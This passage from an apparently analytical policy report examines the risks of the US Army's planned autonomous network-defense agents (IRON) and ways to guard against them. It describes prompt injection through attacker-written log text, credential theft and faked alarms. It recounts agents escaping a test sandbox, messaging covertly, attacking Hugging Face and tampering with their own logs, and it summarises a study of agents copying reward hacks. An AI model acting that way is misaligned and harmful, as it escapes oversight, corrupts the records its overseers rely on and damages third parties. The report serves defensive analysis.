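IRON will also have to run for months, much longer than the systems in these tests, and keep working when thousands of alerts arrive at once. Several entries in the AI Cyber Challenge broke down within six days, even though expert teams had spent two years preparing.

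A cyber range can test much of this safely. The Army could copy part of its network, remove some of the logs, flood IRON with alerts and see how it responds. But a range can't show what share of alerts on the real network come from attacks. On ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts came from an attack. The share on a working network is usually far lower, so more of IRON's actions there would be mistakes.

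Only a trial on the live network can show how much IRON's mistakes disrupt soldiers' work and how much time it saves analysts after subtracting the time they spend checking its decisions. If IRON only recorded what it would have done, as in Microsoft's audit mode, the Army wouldn't see the full effect of interruptions, so it would eventually have to let IRON isolate some real computers, preferably ones whose users can manage without them for an hour. Real attacks may be rare during a short trial, so a red team would have to stage additional ones.

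## Could the agents give attackers new openings?

An attacker can try to misuse any program on a network, and all these possible ways in make up the network's "attack surface". In August, Wayne Sok, the product manager, asked companies to help the Army add agents without enlarging that surface. Lawrence reported him as saying that if the agents were vulnerable and adversaries attacked them, "now we're exposed".

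Sok has good reason to worry, because IRON's agents would read text that attackers can write and would also have permission to change the network. An attacker could try to use that text to persuade an agent to block traffic or disconnect a server. A firewall can also block traffic, but it can't be persuaded to, and a chatbot that people manipulate usually can't disconnect a server.

### Hostile text in the evidence

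Prompt injection means hiding instructions for an AI model in text that it processes as part of its work. It can succeed because the model receives its instructions and the data it is analyzing as one stream of text, and may treat some of the data as instructions.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security logs are full of text that attackers choose, such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. Someone with no access to a network can therefore feed text to its AI analyst just by sending a request that the network logs.

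Pandey and Bhujang tested this on GPT-4o-mini with 120 records of attacks in each condition. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but false claims of authority worked 68% of the time. Across all the attacks and tasks, the strongest defense cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. The model was small and old and couldn't use tools, so IRON's rates could be very different, but attackers can write to the logs regardless of which model the Army uses.

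Newer models are still vulnerable. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, security evidence with hostile text planted in it. When the models rated how serious an alert was, the planted text turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19–25% of cases. (The paper also gives attack success rates of up to 56%, but those count every wrong answer, including ones the models would have given anyway.)

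Deleting suspicious text can also destroy evidence, such as the address of a criminal server that an intruder has placed next to a hidden instruction. StateFence therefore adjusts its filtering to the task. For example, it removes instructions before a model writes a summary but keeps addresses when the task is to list them. This reduced the harm to 2–6% of cases. But Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote the rules by hand, and some fit their scenarios closely, so the defense might do worse on the Army's alerts.

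Even a low success rate can be enough for a patient attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better models have come out since then, but it would be unsafe to assume that they never fail.

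The most promising defense is the check, described earlier, between the model and its tools, because it can stop an unsafe action even when the model falls for the trick, as it sometimes will. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this defense with three small models that chose tools for running a network. With no defense, hostile text in tickets and logs led the models to unsafe actions in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Adding a safety warning to the models' instructions cut this to 25.6%. Banning the most dangerous tool cut it to 5% but also blocked every legitimate change. The best defense was ordinary code that looked up each risky change in a separate approval record, which the attacker couldn't edit. With this code in place, none of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and all the approved changes went through.

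IRON can't copy this defense, because nobody files a change request before an intrusion. Its check would have to rely on other trusted facts, such as whether the target is an office workstation or a server. With that check, an attacker could still get IRON to isolate the wrong workstation, but not a server.

The Army could also restrict the model to a fixed list of actions, so that it never writes its own commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) combines such a list with a filter that raised detection of hostile log text from 25% to 94.5%. About one in 18 hostile texts would still get past the filter, and an action on the list can do harm if it is applied to the wrong machine.

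### Stolen credentials and compromised connections

An agent needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key, to send commands to a security tool. Anyone who steals them can send the same commands without fooling the model.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They stole cloud and cluster credentials and spread through several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company canceled and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Human thieves could use stolen credentials as the agents did.

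The connections between agents and tools are another target. An attacker who controlled an MCP server, the program that links an agent to a tool, could change the results the model reads, which is another way to carry out prompt injection. The attacker could also alter the model's commands on their way to the tool, and this would work even if the model made no mistakes.

A connection can also have more power than the agent that uses it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let its test agents install software through an internal service. The agents had no internet access but the service did, and they misused it to get online. If the Army limits an agent but gives its MCP server an administrator's account, the agent may effectively have that account's permissions too.

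The usual defense is to follow zero trust's rule of minimal permissions, give each agent its own identity and change credentials often. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. Every test run ended in either a verified result or a logged failure. That is good evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that the system would stop an attacker with stolen credentials. Narrow permissions also have a limit here, because an agent that isolates workstations needs permission to do so, and anyone who steals its credentials gets that permission too.

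Logs often contain credentials, which an agent may leak if it sends the logs to an outside company's model. Hugging Face avoided this risk by analyzing the attack with GLM-5.2, a model it ran on its own computers. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests.

### False alarms on purpose

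An attacker might not need to control IRON if faking an attack made IRON disconnect the Army's own computers. The idea is older than AI. For example, when a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows your username can lock you out.

There seems to be no documented case of an attacker provoking an AI defense into shutting down its own network. However, the threat model in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) includes attackers who trigger false positives. Pasquini and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, planting false information in the data that AI agents used to run computer systems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the manipulation worked 90% of the time on average against agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that three prompt-injection defenses failed to detect it.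 *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes what is probably the same work, in which the agents compromised their own clusters. Software that cleaned the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

Cleaning the data would help less against an intruder who fakes behavior instead of text. If an intruder on one computer tries to log in to a hundred others, the log entries are accurate and there is nothing to clean. A high confidence threshold may not help either, since the intruder is trying to make the evidence look convincing.

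The damage then depends on what IRON may do by itself. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) gives an example of an agent causing damage by accident. The agent sees a server rapidly renaming files, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of a large file migration that staff had approved, and customers lose a service. The paper proposes a framework in which an organization declares in advance which machines an agent may act on, when, and with which actions. In the example, the agent can recommend actions but not take them if its information about planned work is missing or out of date. Kang and colleagues tested the framework on invented scenarios, not on a working network.

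The Army could also cap how many computers IRON may isolate in an hour. Suppose an intruder fakes infections on 300 computers and the cap is 20. In the first hour, 280 keep working, and an analyst has time to notice something odd. But if the infections were real, the same cap would slow the response, leaving 280 infected computers connected after the first hour.

### What happened at Hugging Face

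Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, an incident Sok called a "reality check."

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the trouble began in May, during training, when agents meant to work alone found a way to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They closed some of the holes and restarted the tests.

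In the test, agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had found a way to cheat but thought the grading software would reject the answers they got that way. They attacked Hugging Face partly to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the grader didn't contain, so the attack didn't help them.

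Some agents recognized they were going too far. One paused because the attack looked unauthorized, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part.

Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it saw no sign that they had tampered with its public models. When it disclosed the break-in on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, and it publicly took responsibility two days later.

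OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and delayed its largest training runs. It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the attack as the most severe of its kind that the company had found.

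The comparison with IRON is limited because OpenAI had told these agents to hack and had removed many of their usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal safeguards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But IRON's agents will also face cases they can't solve, for example because a server kept no logs, and they need an acceptable way to give up.

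The incident also supports part of the Army's argument. Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. Its own agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work the company would have expected to take days.

### "None have strayed"

In October, Lt. Gen. Eubank said that none of ARCYBER's agents "have strayed to this point", Lawrence reported. Eubank credited a "tight framework" that allows them only a few basic tasks.

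This is good news, but it's hard to know how much it proves. Eubank didn't say how many tasks the agents had done. If an agent goes wrong once in 1,000 tasks, there's about a 61% chance of seeing no failures in the first 500. In June, OpenAI could also have truthfully said that its agents had never attacked another company, even though they were already breaking their rules. A report of no failures is stronger evidence if someone was looking closely for them.

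The statement covers agents that ARCYBER built, not those that AWS and WWT will supply. It also describes agents under tight limits, which Eubank plans to loosen as the agents improve. A good record under tight limits would be weaker evidence of how the agents will behave once those limits are loosened.

### Can agents copy each other's bad behavior?

Project Griffin is meant to create a group of agents, so one agent's mistake could influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this happens.

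Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

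Some agents copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Warnings from honest agents helped a lot if they came early, but once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The choice of model made a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the Army shouldn't assume that one company's models are always safer.

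IRON's network-defense agents resemble this setup in one important way, because they may read each other's tickets. Suppose one agent closes difficult alerts as "harmless" without investigating, and the ticket system accepts this. Other agents might treat those tickets as examples of good work. Real attacks would go unnoticed while the figures for closed tickets improved.

The experiments are quite different from the Army's pilot in other ways. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. An agent investigating an alert rarely faces a simple test it could cheat on. The habit of cheating also faded quickly when a new agent took over. When new agents received only written notes from an earlier agent, 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen an empty record. The Army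 could therefore reduce the risk by starting a new session for each alert and having people check a sample of closed tickets before other agents can read them.

### Which risks would IRON's safeguards reduce?

The solicitation requires a kill switch, an undo function and an audit trail. The Army hasn't published detailed designs for these features, so the judgments in this table are based on what each is supposed to do.

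| Problem | Kill switch | Undo function | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text makes an agent dismiss a real attack | No help | No help | Helps people find the mistake later |
| Hostile text or a fake attack makes IRON isolate healthy computers | Stops isolations that are still pending | Reconnects the computers | Shows what evidence IRON used |
| A thief uses an agent's credentials | Helps only if the commands go through IRON | May not cover the thief's commands | May miss commands sent directly to a tool |
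| An agent breaks the rules and others copy it | Stops pending actions | Reverses commands, but other agents may already have read the bad example | Helps if the agents can't change it |

The kill switch and the undo function stop or reverse actions, so they can't help when IRON fails to act. An intruder who wants to stay hidden would much rather have IRON dismiss an alert than isolate a computer. The random checks of dismissed alerts suggested earlier would catch some of these mistakes, but people should do them, because text that fools IRON could also fool another agent.

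Attackers could even exploit the kill switch. If an attacker fakes enough infections, the operators will probably press it, and the network's defense will slow to human speed just as the real attack starts. Operators should be able to stop one type of action, or the agents in one part of the network, without turning everything off.

An audit trail is useful only if the agents can't edit it. Forlini reports that in the Hugging Face incident, agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Kang and colleagues recommend sending records through a one-way channel to storage that the agent can't rewrite. This keeps the record intact, but someone still has to read it. If another AI model does, any hostile text in the record could manipulate that model too.

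Kang and colleagues also want at least two independent ways to stop an agent, in case an attacker disables one, and regular rehearsals of the undo function. If a rehearsal fails, the agent may not act alone until a rehearsal succeeds. The Army could easily adopt that rule during the pilot, and would learn whether the undo function works before needing it in an emergency.

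## When may an agent act without a human's approval?

ARCYBER said in October 2026 that its own agents did nothing without human oversight. "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," Eubank told an Army conference, Ceder reported. But Project Griffin's solicitation calls for a system that isolates computers and blocks traffic by itself, and the Army hasn't explained how it reconciles that requirement with ARCYBER's statement. In August, Pugh spoke of agents that would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", according to Lawrence.

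### What "human in the loop" means at ARCYBER

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Eubank doesn't always separate the two. In August he described people as "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*.

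Ceder also reports that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. These check-ins can't be the only approval if a person really approves each action. The agents probably search logs and draft findings fairly freely, and people check the results before anyone changes the network. A daily check would come far too late to stop IRON, which isolates a computer within two minutes.

Each ARCYBER agent gets a work role that a human could hold, such as host analyst or data engineer, and a job qualification record like a soldier's. It trains to the same standard as a person, then goes on a mission with a human watching. When it makes a mistake, people correct it and it trains again. A governance board inside ARCYBER decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Officials haven't described the board's criteria, but if Eubank meant "all work" literally, the board had not yet approved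 any task for unsupervised work.

Treating agents like soldiers gives the board a familiar standard, but a test predicts an agent's performance less reliably than a person's. A soldier who handles 20 practice intrusions well will probably ask for help when the next one looks strange, whereas an agent may handle the same 20 and then confidently misread a small variation. Every copy of the agent will share the flaw. The board would also have to requalify an agent after each update to its model.

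### Who sets the rules for Project Griffin?

Task Force Lexington, the team of about ten people that builds ARCYBER's agents, took about 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows, according to DefenseScoop. Anyone in the command who wants to use AI, even to write routine situation reports, can ask the team for help. The team also shares tools with the Pentagon's cyber defense command.

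Lexington's rules may carry over to Griffin, because Task Force Secure, which is to run IRON, also belongs to ARCYBER. Eubank has not said that they will.

They might not, for several reasons. Eubank said ARCYBER had "purposely" avoided the leading commercial AI models, partly because of token costs and weak AI governance. AWS and WWT may use those models, and ARCYBER may be unable to retrain a supplier's model after each mistake. The two approaches also differ in how they grant freedom, since Lexington's agents earn it task by task from a board, while IRON is to have confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust. Unless someone reconciles the approaches, two agents on the same network could follow different rules for the same laptop.

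### The case for letting agents act

According to Axios, Eubank argued in April that if AI only augments people's work, "we're going to be more behind than we believe". An attacker's agent doesn't wait for permission, but if a person must approve every defensive response, even perfect software has to wait for that person.

Pugh asked reporters whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, and suggested that during a conflict with many attacks "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime", Breaking Defense reported. Eubank told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how much risk the Army will accept from agents in different circumstances.

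The Army hasn't published such a scale. A simple version might let agents block a foreign address for an hour in peacetime, isolate office workstations during a crisis, and disconnect servers only in war. The Army could then set these limits in advance rather than leave them to a tired officer in the middle of the night.

A setting reserved for wartime will be untested when a war starts. If IRON first gets permission to disconnect servers on the first night of a war, the Army will discover its mistakes that night. An enemy who knows that the thresholds drop in a crisis also has more reason to fake attacks during one. The Army could find some mistakes earlier by rehearsing the wartime settings in peacetime, on a part of the network that can tolerate the disruption, but rehearsal wouldn't remove the enemy's incentive to fake attacks.

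### The case for asking first

Eubank called the balance between agent autonomy and human approval a "delicate dance" because agents act so much faster than people. An agent that misunderstands an alert could wrongly isolate hundreds of computers before an analyst finishes reading the first ticket, whereas an analyst making the same mistake might isolate a few in an hour.

Agents can also trigger each other's actions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes an emerging world in which autonomous systems interact and possibly compete at machine speed, often with little human oversight. This could happen on a small scale within the Army, since ARCYBER already has agents that hunt for intruders and agents that play attackers. Suppose IRON mistakes a hunting agent's searches for an intrusion and isolates the agent's computer. The agent continues from a second computer, and IRON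 mistakes this for an intruder spreading and isolates that computer too. A person who knew about both agents would probably see the problem immediately.

People who want more autonomy can argue that approving every action is a slow way to prevent a runaway error. A cap on isolations per hour would stop most of the damage, and the two teams could tell IRON which agents are friendly. Both measures are good safeguards against foreseeable errors.

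Responsibility is a harder problem to solve with software. Suppose IRON disconnects a server without approval and a unit loses its maps. An administrator set the threshold, a board cleared the task, a company supplied the model, and the officer on duty was busy with another attack. Each can blame the others. The military already uses automatic systems, and a commander can take responsibility for a firewall rule without approving every connection it blocks. The same could work for IRON if one named person took responsibility for each threshold and understood how often it would lead to mistakes.

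Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an analyst receives 200 requests to isolate computers in an eight-hour shift. She has 2.4 minutes for each if she does nothing else. If 99% of the requests are correct, she can approve all of them without reading any and be right 198 times. The other two approvals take healthy computers offline, and the records show that a human approved both.

When AI selects military targets, commanders are supposed to verify each one independently. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that serious failures could happen even with humans in the loop. Network defense has lower stakes and far more decisions, so reviewers may be more tempted to click "approve" without checking.

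If analysts approve requests without thinking about them, approval adds delay without adding safety. The Army could respond by letting the agent act without approval, or by asking analysts to approve fewer actions and giving them time to think about each. It could also test analysts by occasionally inserting requests it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch, much as airport scanners show screeners images of fake weapons.

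### When is an action worth the risk?

A simple rule makes the tradeoff concrete. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *C* the cost of acting when it isn't, and *L* the loss if a real attack goes unanswered. If IRON acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an unanswered attack does 20 units of harm, wrongly isolating a laptop does 1, and wrongly isolating a command server does 50. IRON should then isolate the laptop when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, and the server when it exceeds 50/70, or about 71%.

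War changes the bars, but not always in the direction Pugh suggests.

| Situation | Bar for the laptop | Bar for the command server |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: an unanswered attack costs 20 | 5% | 71% |
| War: an unanswered attack costs 200, and mistakes cost the same as before | 0.5% | 20% |
| War: an unanswered attack costs 200, and mistakes cost ten times as much as before | 5% | 71% |

If only *L* rises, IRON should act on much weaker evidence, but if *C* rises by the same factor, the evidence required stays the same because the rule depends only on the ratio between them. War could easily raise both. A headquarters that can manage without a server for an hour in peacetime may be unable to do without it for a minute during a battle. A sensible continuum would therefore require less evidence in war for acting on office laptops, and perhaps more for acting on the servers that units in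 combat depend on.

The rule also assumes that disconnecting a machine does no harm when the attack is real. This is reasonable if the intruder was about to destroy the server anyway. If the intruder is only reading files, the users still lose a working server, and IRON should act only when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*. The laptop's threshold stays at 5%, but with the peacetime values IRON should never disconnect the server, because that would do 50 units of harm to prevent a loss of 20.

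The most important omission is the option of asking a person. Suppose an analyst is always right, but a quarter of the damage from a real attack happens before she answers, and her time counts as a loss of 0.1 units. Asking her then leads to an average loss of 5*p* + 0.1. With the original peacetime figures, the probability of an attack needed to justify acting without approval rises from 5% to about 15% for the laptop, and from 71% to about 91% for the server. Below those thresholds, asking is better unless the probability is under about 0.7%, when the alert isn't worth her time.

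If the attacker is so fast that 90% of the damage happens before she answers, the bars fall back to about 5% and 73%, and asking is hardly worth it. This is the Army's argument about machine speed. Whether it holds depends on how much damage attackers do in the minutes a person needs to answer, which the Army could measure with a red team.

Even a 5% bar can look reckless, since up to 19 of every 20 laptops isolated near the bar would be healthy. Microsoft requires 99% precision for its own automatic containment. One reason for such caution is that the rule ignores how mistakes compound. Isolating one laptop may do 1 unit of harm, but isolating all 500 in a headquarters does far more than 500 units.

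Someone also has to choose *C* and *L*, and a security officer and the commander who needs the server will probably choose very different numbers. If they wrote the numbers down, they would at least have to argue about them before an attack, and there would be a record of who had accepted the risk.

### Which rules apply on the Army's own network and beyond it?

The military has broad authority over its own computers, so disconnecting an Army laptop is mostly a matter of internal orders. US military doctrine calls this kind of work "internal defensive measures". The 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12, the manual on cyberspace operations, distinguishes it from "response actions", which are defensive operations conducted outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. Response actions need a separate military order and careful attention to the rules of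 engagement.

Who owns the computer therefore matters more than whether the purpose is defensive. Suppose an intruder controls an Army laptop through a server abroad. IRON could block that server's address at the Army's firewall, which affects only the Army's traffic. Deleting the intruder's files from the foreign server would be a response action. The server might belong to a hospital that the intruder had also hacked, and the hospital's government might see the deletion as an American attack. Federal law also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations.

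The commands that the Army has named for IRON all go through its own security tools, so they should stay on the internal side. Deception could be harder to classify. A fake list of passwords on an Army server is internal, but a fake file that runs code on the thief's computer reaches someone else's machine. This matters more for Panoptic Junction's planned deception agents than for IRON.

The Department of Defense's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to IRON. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so a tool that isolates the Army's own laptops would probably be exempt on both grounds.

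CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive defined autonomous weapons and made most of them go through a demanding review by senior officials. It also points out that the directive did not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it did, and that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. As far as this directive is concerned, then, ARCYBER keeps a human in the loop by choice and could loosen that practice.

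The directive may be changing, so the 2023 text's exemption for cyberspace may not last. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline was early September. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he was concerned a rushed update could cut testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force.

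The memorandum also requires a new policy within the same 90 days on AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes many military networks, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). This requirement may matter more to Project Griffin. According to the summary, the memorandum also makes commanders personally accountable for censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance, but that wouldn't settle who is responsible if an agent wrongly disconnects a server.

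The suppliers are unlikely to set their own limits on IRON, so the limits will have to come mostly from the government. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Pugh acknowledged in August that autonomous agents raise policy and legal questions at different levels. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’* wanted the military to write rules of engagement before fully deploying new cyber capabilities, but expected the technology to arrive long before the guidance.

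### Is ECHOTRIBBLE the same kind of system?

ARCYBER is also planning AI agents for attack, in a separate program called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes one document, circulated by ARCYBER to possible contractors, that describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would find and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat or deleting it from the target.

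The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with ARCYBER's technology center, received 65 white papers and heard five companies present in October, according to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). The organizers chose one company on October 8 but didn't name it. Slides from June showed a prototype due about November 23, roughly six months after the work was to start. Since the choice came only in October, that date has probably slipped into 2027.

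AWS and 28 other organizations attended the June event for ECHOTRIBBLE. Attending doesn't mean that AWS won the work or that software is shared between the programs, whose published requirements are nearly opposite.

| | Project Griffin | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Defend the Army's networks | Attack adversaries' systems |
| Where the agents act | The Army's part of the US military network | Foreign networks, including computers with no outside connection |
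| Human control | Adjustable thresholds and a kill switch | Preset triggers and "minimal human oversight" |
| Records | A ticket and an audit trail for every action | Few reports back to the Army, with hidden transmissions |
| After the action | An undo function | The agents effectively delete themselves |

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI a mandate to neutralize threats. He said AI systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarizes two more of Biddle's interviews. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worried that an agent on its way to a target might also shut down an American water utility that the enemy was using as a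 base. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, said current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. ARCYBER did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

Marcellino's objection applies to Project Griffin almost unchanged, because an agent that doesn't understand what a server is for can disconnect it at the worst moment, whether the server belongs to the enemy or to the Army. Krueger's objection applies in part, because IRON's agents could also choose the wrong target, and the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can leave the network where they are supposed to stay. But if IRON can send commands only to the Army's own security tools, most of its mistakes should affect the Army's own systems, where the Army can notice and reverse them.

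Anderson's objection applies mainly to offense, because IRON doesn't need to travel through a water utility. A defensive agent can still harm bystanders through hidden dependencies, for example by isolating a server that another unit's radio link needs. The Army can map those dependencies much more easily on its own network than on an enemy's.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, also exempts ECHOTRIBBLE, because the exemption covers both defensive and offensive cyberspace capabilities. The policy would not apply to the agents, even though Biddle describes them as autonomous weapons.
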